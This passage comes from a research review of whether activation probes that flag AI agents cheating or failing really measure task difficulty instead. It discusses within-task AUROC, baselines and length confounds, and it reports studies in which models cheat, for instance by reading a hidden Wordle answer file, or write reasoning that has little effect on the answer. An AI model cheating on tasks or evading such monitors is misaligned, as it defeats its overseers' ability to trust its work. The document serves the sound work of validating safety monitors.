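Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, predicted problem difficulty from the internal activations of 60 models, using 500 problems from each dataset. The best rank correlation was 0.88 on AMC maths problems and 0.81 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Both sets have difficulty scores based on human performance. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with difficulty scores based on language models' performance. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode difficulty for humans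 better than difficulty for models. However, AMC and GSM8K differ in much more than the source of their scores, and GSM8K probably covers a narrower range of difficulty. Each correlation is also the best of many combinations of model, layer and token position.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, which both of these researchers also worked on, removed the difference in datasets by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own pass rate. Noisy labels may explain some of the gap. The lowest figures, 0.40 to 0.58, came from GPT-OSS-20B, which had only five attempts per problem. Its figure fell as reasoning effort increased, perhaps partly because more of its pass rates were close to 1. But the probes still reached only 0.64 for two Qwen maths models that had fifty attempts per problem, so noise is unlikely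 to be the whole explanation.

Much of this difficulty can be predicted from the wording. On the same problems, a predictor using only word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty, while question length alone reached 0.15. The sceptic's case still holds, because a cheating probe that responds to words typical of hard problems is responding to difficulty.

However, the signal isn't tied to English vocabulary. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2026) translated the AMC problems into 20 other languages and tested four models. Probes reached average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 when fitted and tested in the same language, and 0.76 to 0.78 when tested in a different one. The cross-language figures use the best layer for each pair of languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was typically around the middle of the network,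 while the best layer for a single language was near the end. At that later layer, the cross-language correlation was 0.18 lower. The probes could still be using equations and numbers, which survive translation.

Lee and colleagues looked at whether a difficulty probe just measures how unsure the model is about its next token (its entropy). Their probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted annotated difficulty well, averaging 2.7 for maths problems at level 3 and 9.6 for problems at level 9. In the individual responses they examined, the tokens that the probe marked as difficult were often not the ones with high entropy. These were case studies, so they show that the probe's difficulty scores and entropy can differ, but not how often.

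Huang and colleagues ran the strictest controls, on planning questions. They trained probes to predict both difficulties of each question, and tested them on a type of task that was absent from the fitting data. For Qwen3.5-27B, the results were:

| Predictor | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 2.72 |
| Probe after removing what surface properties predict | 3.60 |
| Surface properties alone | 3.81 |
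| Type of task | 4.00 |
| Probe fitted to shuffled difficulties | 4.24 |

The surface properties were features of the planning problem, such as the number of actions and the length of the plan. Before fitting the probe in the second row, Huang and colleagues subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from those properties. This removed about two thirds of the probe's advantage over the task-type predictor. In the smaller 9B model, the same step raised the error only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.37. The shuffled probe shows that the method doesn't find difficulty in random labels. The task-type predictor is a weak comparison, because a task's type is little help in predicting its difficulty when the fitting data included no questions of that type. Huang and colleagues also chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which makes the probe look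 more accurate than it is.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026), Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues used reasoning length to measure difficulty. They had one model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempt 497 olympiad problems twice each, and trained probes on four models to predict how much it wrote. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 with Qwen's reasoning length. A predictor using only word frequencies reached 0.60, and simple surface features explained about half the variance in the probes' scores. Many of the length labels were too low because Qwen reached its 32,768-token limit at least once on 194 of the problems. Taking the lengths from one reference model keeps the other three models' own attempts out of the measure, but it also means the measure is how long Qwen writes. Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that they had no shuffled-probe control.

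Together, these results are strong evidence that a model's activations contain information about difficulty before it starts its answer, at least in maths, programming contests and formal planning. A probe can use this information whenever it helps predict the probe's labels. A particular probe may still not use it, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a cheating direction could be almost unrelated to a difficulty direction.

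The coding team therefore has to check its own feature. It can plot the feature's score against each task's pass rate, using only honest attempts so that cheating can't raise the scores. It could also write a standard and a hard version of each task, as Thaman did. If the feature's score is higher on honest attempts at the hard versions, difficulty caused the rise, provided that nothing else about the tasks changed, but in practice harder versions are often longer too.

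### From difficulty to bad behaviour

Hard tasks produce more failures by definition. Whether they produce more cheating or other bad behaviour is a separate question, and a team can answer it for its own data by grouping tasks by pass rate and calculating how often the behaviour occurs in each group. With just two groups, easy and hard, the AUROC that difficulty alone can achieve is

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of cheating attempts on hard tasks − share of honest attempts on hard tasks)

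For o3, the two shares would be 62% and 48%, which gives 0.57.

Roth and colleagues made games harder by changing one setting at a time. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, increased the disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled the 15-puzzle with up to 50 random moves. The ways to cheat stayed available throughout, so the rise in cheating they found for most models is good evidence that difficulty causes cheating. But the individual rates are rough, because each model played each game only ten times at each level, and one playthrough changes a rate by ten percentage points.

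In another experiment they kept the task the same and made cheating harder. The answer to a Wordle game was in a file. In the easiest version the prompt gave the file's location, and in the hardest the file was encrypted and stored in a crowded set of folders. For three of the five models, cheating fell as the file became harder to find and use. The other two cheated every time when the prompt gave the location and never otherwise. In ordinary benchmarks, the task and cheating may get harder together. A serious software project may have bugs that are harder to fix and tests that are harder to fool, so the rate of cheating could rise, stay flat or fall as tasks get harder. The team can't assume that its tasks follow the pattern of Roth's games.

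Some unwanted behaviour, such as writing more reasoning after the answer is settled, is more common on easy tasks. This is a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to supervise the model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early a probe could predict a model's final answer with how early another language model could tell it from the written reasoning. It measured the difference between the rates at which the two became more accurate as the reasoning went on, so a value near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

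These two sets differ in more than difficulty, since one mostly tests recall and the other requires several steps of reasoning. A comparison of model sizes avoids that problem because every model answered the same MMLU questions. The probe could predict the largest model's final answer early, but it began near chance for the smallest. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, suggests in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that this is because the same questions are harder for smaller models. But the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so the trend isn't smooth. A probe meant to detect this kind of empty reasoning could be detecting easy questions instead.

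In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern when they took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to a wrong one, and made it continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B, the wrong step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, where its normal accuracy was 86.5%. The figure was 22.3% on a general knowledge test, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks where its normal accuracy was 57.9%. So the written reasoning often had little effect on the answers to easy questions, while mistakes in it were more likely to carry through on hard ones. Whether difficulty makes the outcome better or worse therefore depends on whether the concern is reasoning that has little effect on the answer or mistakes that carry through to it.

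The inserted mistakes were mostly numerical on GSM8K and verbal elsewhere, but that doesn't explain the trend. When Jia and Mu put verbal mistakes into GSM8K solutions, only 6.5% led to wrong answers, whereas numerical mistakes in harder arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Some of the wrong answers may be ordinary failures, since a model working near its limit could go wrong after any disturbance. However, the continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted text than those that ignored the mistake, which is evidence against this explanation. The effect of difficulty is large enough to make a probe look accurate. With equal numbers of cases from the easiest and hardest datasets, a score that only identified the dataset would predict which mistakes lead to wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77.

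The direction of the relation can also change between datasets, even when the behaviour is nominally the same. Ishraq and colleagues used their difficulty probe to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. On 34 competition cases, answers to easier problems tended to survive more often (AUROC 0.88). On 137 cases from MATH, another set of competition problems, they tended to survive less often (AUROC 0.35). Ishraq and colleagues trace most of the reversal to one type of rewrite, which moved a problem into a different setting. Most of the MATH labels depended on this rewrite, which was used on 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. On the 39 problems without it, the original direction returned, though they chose this subset after seeing the reversal. The coding team therefore has to recalculate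 the rates whenever it changes the tasks or how it labels them, because a relation between difficulty and cheating in one collection of tasks may not hold in the next.

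## Comparing attempts at the same problem

A team can control for difficulty without measuring it by running its agent several times on the same task and comparing the attempts. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may cheat on one attempt and work honestly on the next. Because the task is the same, a difference in the feature's score between attempts can't be due to difficulty or anything else fixed before the attempt starts, such as the topic, the wording of the prompt, the source dataset, or how easy the tests are to edit.

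### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Suppose a score earns one point for each pair of attempts in which a success ranks above a failure, and half a point for each tie. Its AUROC is then its points divided by the number of pairs. Some pairs come from a single problem and the rest join attempts at two different problems, so

pooled AUROC = (points within problems + points between problems) / (all pairs)

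Let λ be the share of pairs that come from a single problem. The points earned within problems are then λ × (all pairs) × (within-problem AUROC), and the points earned between problems are (1 − λ) × (all pairs) × (between-problem AUROC). Dividing by the number of pairs gives

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) uses this identity to explain why a high pooled AUROC gives little information about individual attempts. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any score on any data.

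A score that depends only on the problem has the same value for every attempt at it. Any two attempts at the same problem are therefore tied, so the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the score ranks the problems. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* are an example, because they use activations from before the model writes its first token, which are the same on every attempt with the same prompt. Several of the probes predicted success with an AUROC above 0.7, but none could distinguish two attempts at one question.

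The value of λ depends only on the outcomes. If problem i has sᵢ successes and fᵢ failures, then

λ = Σ sᵢfᵢ / (Σ sᵢ × Σ fᵢ)

With one attempt per problem, either sᵢ or fᵢ is zero for every problem, so λ is zero. The pooled AUROC then equals the between-problem AUROC, and the within-problem AUROC can't be computed because there are no within-problem pairs. A team with such data has to collect more attempts per problem or test whether its feature improves on a predictor that uses only the question.

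### Two issues, ten attempts each

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe an agent that attempted two issues in Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved one issue nine times and the other once. Suppose a score is 0.9 for every attempt at the easy issue and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one:

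| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy issue | Easy issue | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard issue | Hard issue | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy issue | Hard issue | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard issue | Easy issue | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Of the 100 pairs, 18 compare attempts at the same issue, so λ is 0.18. The score gets 9 of 18 possible points on these pairs, an AUROC of 0.5, and 81 of 82 on the pairs that compare attempts at different issues.

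In a benchmark of realistic size, λ is much smaller. With 50 issues like the easy one and 50 like the hard one, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs (0.36%) compare attempts at the same issue. If the score ranked attempts at the same issue perfectly, and its ranking between issues stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.002. λ is also small in real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well a model's certainty about its next token predicts a correct answer, found that 99.05% of the pairs in its data joined different questions. One of its measures had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 and a within-question AUROC of 0.583.

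### Early signals in maths problems

Several papers report that probes can predict early in a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be right, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut tested how much of this performance could come from the problem alone.

Bulut pre-registered one part of the study, fixing the rules before seeing the results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 problems from the MATH benchmark. A baseline predictor used only what was known before the first token: the problem's human difficulty rating, its topic, five simple statistics of its text, and which model was answering. A second predictor also used 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about its next token and how much its activations changed from one token to the next.

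On held-out problems, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the second predictor 0.85. The gain was 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes both zero and gains large enough to matter. The test had only 33 attempts, and the baseline was already perfect on the 16 by Gemma, so the early measurements could not improve on it there. On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding the early measurements lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, and the interval for that change also included zero. The test didn't detect a useful early signal, but it was too small to rule one out.

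The evidence from public data is stronger. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems and scored each solution by the share of other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the question nor the reasoning, and for 92% of the problems it is based on only one other solution. It still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the published range for probes. The score reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B.

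These figures show that difficulty could produce the published results. To test whether it did in one case, Bulut reconstructed a probe that Joey David described in 2025, which predicted success from the first four tokens of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.84. David's data had one attempt per problem, while Bulut used a public collection of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's attempts at 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Bulut ran the recorded text back through the model to get its activations, then fitted the same kind of probe.

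After four tokens, the reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the original. Bulut then applied it to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, using all 256 attempts at each. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to token 512.

Even the pooled score fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed around 0.55 from token 32 on. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the question, which is still present in the activations just after the prompt but fades as the model writes. That fits both results, since information about the question can't help distinguish between attempts at the same problem.

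A probe fitted to many problems at once could miss a signal within individual problems, so Bulut ran two further checks after seeing the main result. A probe fitted after subtracting each problem's average activations was at chance at token 4, reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem showed a strong early signal in only three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. Those three problems accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures.

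On two of the three problems, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones. The model seems to have answered without reasoning first, which was visible from the first tokens. On the third, successes and failures had similar lengths, so the difference must lie in what the model wrote. But the probe fitted to other problems scored 0.33 there, worse than chance, so this signal didn't carry over. Bulut found no early signal on the problems with the most failures.

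The study has clear limits. The models in the pre-registered test were small, and Bulut ran them in compressed 4-bit form. The reconstruction used a 4-bit copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. All the probing was on maths, and GPQA was used only for the pass-rate score. The narrow interval around 0.496 is for an average, so a few problems could still have a strong signal, and Bulut found some that did.

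The study also doesn't show that earlier papers reported wrong numbers, or that activations never contain information about a particular attempt. Some of the published probes read the activations just after the model has written an intermediate answer, when the activations may contain more information about that attempt. Bulut predicts that a within-problem test would weaken those results too, but didn't run one.

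### Coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same comparison on agents, which take many steps and see the results of their actions. Two open models attempted 500 software issues ten times each, and the researchers fitted linear probes to the models' activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The same method scored 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, so it could find a signal if there was one. The activations did contain plenty of other information. For instance, probes could identify almost perfectly which software project a task came from.

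The Laguna-XS.2 data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.554 but not one of 0.53, so those runs could still contain a weak early signal.

The signal gets stronger later in a run and with weaker agents. In one collection of runs by three Llama models, the score of a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, measured on the same runs. In another collection, covering 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, but a monitor validated on a weak agent still may not work on a strong one.

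Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on the use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to see when stopping unpromising runs would save enough tokens to solve more tasks. On one set of tasks, stopping runs helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller one. The real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 at that stage. Knowing which tasks were easy was far more useful. With a budget of two million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated chance of success and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

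Everything above concerns failure rather than cheating. Cheating may be easier to detect among attempts at the same problem, because it involves doing something different, and the cheating probe that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 0.987 in that comparison. The coding team still has to run the comparison on its own feature.

### What a score of 0.5 leaves open

If the team's feature has a within-task AUROC near 0.5, the team can no longer say that the feature detects which attempts involve cheating. But difficulty may still cause cheating through the feature. If a hard task raises the feature's activity by the same amount on every attempt, the feature doesn't vary within tasks and scores 0.5, even if it makes cheating more likely. To measure that effect, the team would have to change the feature's activity directly.

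A score of 0.5 may also result from how the probe was fitted. A probe fitted on many tasks together mostly learns whatever best separates the labels, which will often be a difference between tasks. It may give little weight to a weaker signal that differs between attempts at the same task, even though the activations contain that signal.

### Running the comparison

**Number of attempts.** A task contributes only if the agent cheats on some attempts and not on others. It doesn't matter whether any attempt solves the task, so even an impossible task can be useful. If the chance of cheating on one attempt is q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ:

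| Chance of cheating | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | >99% | >99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | >99% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 99% |
| 2% | 8% | 18% | 64% |

Ten attempts per task are enough for an agent that cheats about as often as o3 did in Thaman's benchmark. For an agent that cheats on 2% of attempts, the team would need 50 or more attempts per task, or tasks that tempt the agent more strongly. Every attempt must use the same model, prompt and tools, so that attempts at the same task differ only by chance.

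It is efficient to run a small batch of attempts at every task, then run more at the tasks with mixed outcomes. This selection doesn't favour the feature, because it depends only on outcomes, but it limits the claim to tasks where the outcome varies. In the five collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, only 22% to 41% of the combinations of model and task had both successes and failures.

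All attempts at a task must go together into either the fitting data or the test data. If they are split between the two, the probe can learn to identify the task and predict its usual outcome. Researchers should also read the probe's score at a fixed point, such as after five turns. Reading it a quarter of the way through each run requires knowing how long the run will be. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues read one monitor at the 25% point, its AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

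The within-problem AUROC in the identity counts every pair equally, so a task with five cheating and five honest attempts (25 pairs) counts for more than one with a single cheating attempt and nine honest ones (9 pairs). The alternative is to average the per-task AUROCs with equal weight, which describes how the feature does on a typical task. The choice can change the conclusion. For Gemma 4-26B, Zhou and colleagues got a within-question AUROC of 0.568 when questions counted equally and 0.498 when pairs did. A team should choose which one to rely on before seeing the results, and report both.

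Attempts at the same task resemble each other, so the team can't treat them as independent when estimating the uncertainty in the AUROC. Instead, it draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each task it draws, and recomputes the AUROC. It repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To test whether the AUROC differs from chance, the team repeatedly shuffles the labels among the attempts at each task and counts how often the shuffled AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

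It can also work out in advance how small an effect it could detect. If the feature is useless and no scores tie, the standard deviation of the pair-weighted AUROC is

σ = √(Σ cᵢhᵢ(cᵢ + hᵢ + 1) / 12) / Σ cᵢhᵢ

where cᵢ and hᵢ are the numbers of cheating and honest attempts at task i. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.8σ. With two cheating and eight honest attempts at each task, the team would need about 180 tasks to detect an AUROC of 0.55, but only about 45 to detect 0.60.

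**Fitting on centred activations.** To look for a signal that a pooled probe may have missed, the team subtracts from each attempt's activations the average for all attempts at that task, then fits the probe to what remains. This removes whatever the attempts share, including the effect of difficulty, so the probe has to use the differences between them. The activations don't need to be centred at test time, because subtracting the same vector from every attempt at a task shifts all their scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Another option is to fit a predictor directly to rank attempts at the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this on the Llama runs, it improved early predictions only slightly, to 0.547 after five turns.

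The share of *other* attempts that succeeded is a misleading baseline within a problem, because it changes slightly depending on which attempt is left out. On the easy Django issue, nine of ten attempts succeeded, so the failed attempt scores 9/9 and each successful attempt scores 8/9. The score therefore ranks the failure above every success, and its within-problem AUROC is 0 by construction. A feature's within-problem AUROC should be compared with 0.5 instead.

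### Unsolvable problems and near misses

A problem that the model never solves has no successes to pair with its failures, so a within-problem test of a failure probe leaves it out. To see how much that could omit, it helps to know what kinds of failure a model produces. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted the wrong answers of two Qwen3 models on about 36,000 hard maths problems. They cut each failed attempt at many points, including before any reasoning, and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight times and sometimes 16. They then distinguished three cases:

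- In a *capability gap*, almost no continuation succeeded, even from the bare problem.
- In a *near miss*, the model could still reach the right answer from every point they checked, including the last.
- The remaining attempts could be recovered at first but not after some later step.

For the model with 8 billion parameters, 53% of failed attempts were capability gaps, 9% were near misses, and 38% became unrecoverable partway. A within-problem comparison would therefore provide little information about more than half of this model's failures. Each continuation could use at most 4,096 tokens, so "capability gap" means only that the model failed within that limit.

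Subhnil and colleagues fitted a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its pooled AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after they adjusted for length, difficulty, problem source and two properties of the answer. They counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the probe missed 80% of the capability gaps, 81% of the attempts that became unrecoverable partway, and 47% of the near misses.

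The probe did much worse on capability gaps than on near misses, although capability gaps are the hardest problems and a probe that tracked only difficulty should have done best on them. Grading errors explain little of this, since correcting the identified errors lowered the miss rate for capability gaps only from 79.7% to 77.9%. The difference between near misses and attempts that became unrecoverable also persisted among problems with similar initial chances of success. Where that chance was above 75%, the probe missed 48% of near misses and 82% of attempts that became unrecoverable. The probe therefore seems to pick up something about the attempt as well as the problem. In the smaller 4B model, though, most of the difference between these two kinds of attempt disappeared after adjustment.

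The ranking also depends on how the probe was trained. Another probe used the same activations but was trained to predict the success rates of the continuations. It tended to rank near misses as more likely to be right than attempts that had become unrecoverable, the reverse of the first probe's order. A probe that scores one kind of failure higher than another is therefore not enough to show that the model itself represents the two in that order.

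The study also shows why test attempts should come from new problems. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by attempt instead of by problem, almost 98% of the test attempts shared a problem with the fitting data. The AUROC barely changed, but for the 4B model the adjusted difference in miss rates between unrecoverable attempts and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

### What can still differ between attempts

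Comparing attempts at the same task holds the task's difficulty equal, but one attempt can get into more trouble than another. Many of the failed attempts in Subhnil's data could still have succeeded until about three quarters of the way through. A coding agent that breaks something early has a harder job for the rest of the run, and may then be more likely to cheat. A feature that tracks this kind of trouble, as Anthropic's "desperate" vector may do, could have a high within-task AUROC for cheating without representing cheating, and the sceptic could still fairly call it a difficulty feature. The team could address this by comparing attempts at points where the agent has failed the same number of tests.

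Length is another possibility, as the two problems with unusually short failures in Bulut's study show, but it doesn't always matter within a task. For Laguna-XS.2, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor using only the length of the run so far beat the activation probes when tasks were pooled, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. A team can check whether length matters by computing its within-task AUROC alone.

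A feature may also respond to how soon the model commits to an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and found a signal after 48 tokens that separated right from wrong answers to the same question. But in 78% of the 237 pairs of right and wrong answers, the right one stated its final answer later, so a probe could do well by detecting that the model is about to answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that certainty near the start of a response hardly distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, while certainty near the end did so better. By then the model may have settled on an answer, and the probe may be tracking its confidence in that answer. Lu's experiment with right answers that a model rejected suggests that such confidence is not the same as being right.

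The equivalent for the coding team is cheating that has already begun. If the team wants to claim that the feature predicts cheating, it should measure the feature before the first suspicious action.

The text itself may contain the whole signal. In the study of looped models, a simple predictor based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs, compared with 71% for the probe on the activations. The signal was real and difficulty couldn't explain it, but finding it didn't require looking inside the model.

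## Comparing with predictors that never read the activations

A team with only one attempt at each task can't compare attempts within a task. It can instead build the best predictor possible without the activations, then add the activations and measure how much the prediction improves. A team with many attempts per task should do this too, to find out whether its feature improves on predictions made from the transcript alone.

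The simplest of these predictors use only what the team knows before the model starts, such as the topic or the length of the prompt. Others use the length of the response, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or the confidence it states when asked. The most demanding ones use the text itself, through word counts or a second language model trained to read it.

### How much the activations add

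Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measure the improvement as

gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

where the baseline combines all the cheap predictors. It isn't enough to compare the probe's own AUROC with the baseline's. Two predictors with the same AUROC may make different mistakes, in which case combining them helps, or the same mistakes, in which case it doesn't.

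Li and colleagues fitted a separate predictor to each kind of information, then fitted a small logistic regression to weight the predictors' scores. They fitted this regression with and without an extra score from a linear probe on the activations. Nothing else differed, so any change in AUROC came from the extra score. The regression must be fitted on scores for examples that the individual predictors haven't seen, because otherwise a predictor that has memorised its fitting data gets too much weight.

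They predicted errors by two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In one task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
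| Catalogue numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probe looked strongest by itself on the catalogue task, but it also added the least there to predictors that never read the activations. A predictor that used only the number in Qwen's response already reached 0.98 on that task. Because the same numbers could appear in both the fitting and test data, this predictor could do well just by learning which numbers don't exist.

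AUROC can't exceed 1, so a strong baseline also leaves little room for improvement. The four gains are between 14% and 24% of the gap between the baseline's AUROC and 1, so they are more alike as percentages of that gap than as raw figures.

A weak baseline, by contrast, inflates the gain. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the first baseline used only the text of the option Llama chose. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.7689 and the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Removing the confidence and sampling signals from the baseline increased the gain but made the combined predictor worse. A team can increase its gain by leaving information out of the baseline, so it should always report what the baseline contained and how well it performed.

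With many attempts per task, the team can calculate the same difference using within-task AUROCs. Question features are identical across attempts at the same task, so they can't help rank those attempts. That leaves only length, confidence and text to compare with the activations.

To get an interval for a gain, the team resamples whole tasks, as in the within-task comparison, and records the difference between the two AUROCs in each resample. Both AUROCs must come from the same resample because a resample that happens to contain clear-cut cases raises both, and subtracting removes most of that shared noise.

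If the interval includes zero, the team hasn't detected a gain, but there may still be one. The test may be too small, or the probe may miss useful information in the activations. When Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe for Qwen's multiple-choice answers with a small neural network, the gain fell from 0.0289 to 0.0045, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0095. Both probes used the same activations, so a team that tried only the neural network would have missed a real gain.

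A team can claim that the activations add nothing useful only if it decides in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.02, and the interval for the gain lies entirely below it. Qwen's result on the catalogue task meets that standard, with an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0028. The gain is probably real but too small to matter for most purposes.

### What the question alone predicts

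For the coding team, the question features might be the topic, prompt length, number of files and share of other models that fail the task. The last feature can be a strong predictor by itself, as it was in Shi and Assunção's data.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) included the question's category in one of its baselines. Category was an especially strong feature because accuracy varied widely between categories (62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%). A probe on the activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. Within single categories, the probe led by 3.0 points in one and trailed by 2.5 in another. None of these differences is larger than the variation between test folds, which was 3 to 6 points.

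The same study argues that activations should be more useful for predicting whether a model will refuse or make something up than for predicting whether its answer is correct. The model itself decides whether to refuse or make something up, the study reasons, but correctness also depends on facts outside the model. By that argument, activations could add more to a prediction of cheating, which is something the agent does, than to a prediction of failure.

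A feature that predicts bad outcomes better than question features do can still be tracking difficulty, because no list of question features captures everything that makes a task hard. A stricter baseline is a probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. This probe does use activations, but it can't use anything about the attempt. If the team's feature, measured later, predicts outcomes better than this probe, the improvement probably comes from something that happened during the attempt.

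Such question-only probes are useful in themselves. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses them to route each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

Activations that predict whether a model will answer correctly may reveal little that is specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. In the standard evaluation, the model's own activations gave no advantage over the other model's. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models mostly get the same questions right.

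This is compatible with the finding in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people, since a question can be easy for most models and hard for most students. The coding team can run the same check by giving its prompts to another model and fitting a probe to that model's activations. If that probe predicts the agent's cheating equally well, the team has no evidence that its own probe detects anything specific to the agent.

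### Response length

Length can predict hallucination partly because a longer response gives the model more chances to make an error. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of being false, a response with five statements has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with thirty has a 79% chance.

The length predictors that rivalled other detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* used the mean and spread of answer lengths, across several answers to the same question. The study also found that length can affect the labels. Many studies label an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, using a score called ROUGE-L. For a correct answer that contains the whole reference, the score is

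ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in reference) / (words in reference + words in answer)

A common rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is two words long, a correct sentence of 11 words scores 0.31 and passes, while one of 12 words scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. A feature that tracks length would then seem to detect errors.

Such labels can have a large effect. One detector, based on the model's average confidence in its words, had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral-7B on a set of search questions when ROUGE was used to label the answers, but only 0.584 when a language model judged them.

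Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models that interpret chest X-rays, and collected 15,408 responses. A predictor that used length, stated confidence, the type of request and the number of findings in the X-ray reached an AUROC of 0.858. Length alone reached 0.843. (Elsewhere they give 0.782 for length across all responses. A predictor with one input normally ranks responses in the same order as that input, so the two figures probably come from different selections of responses.)

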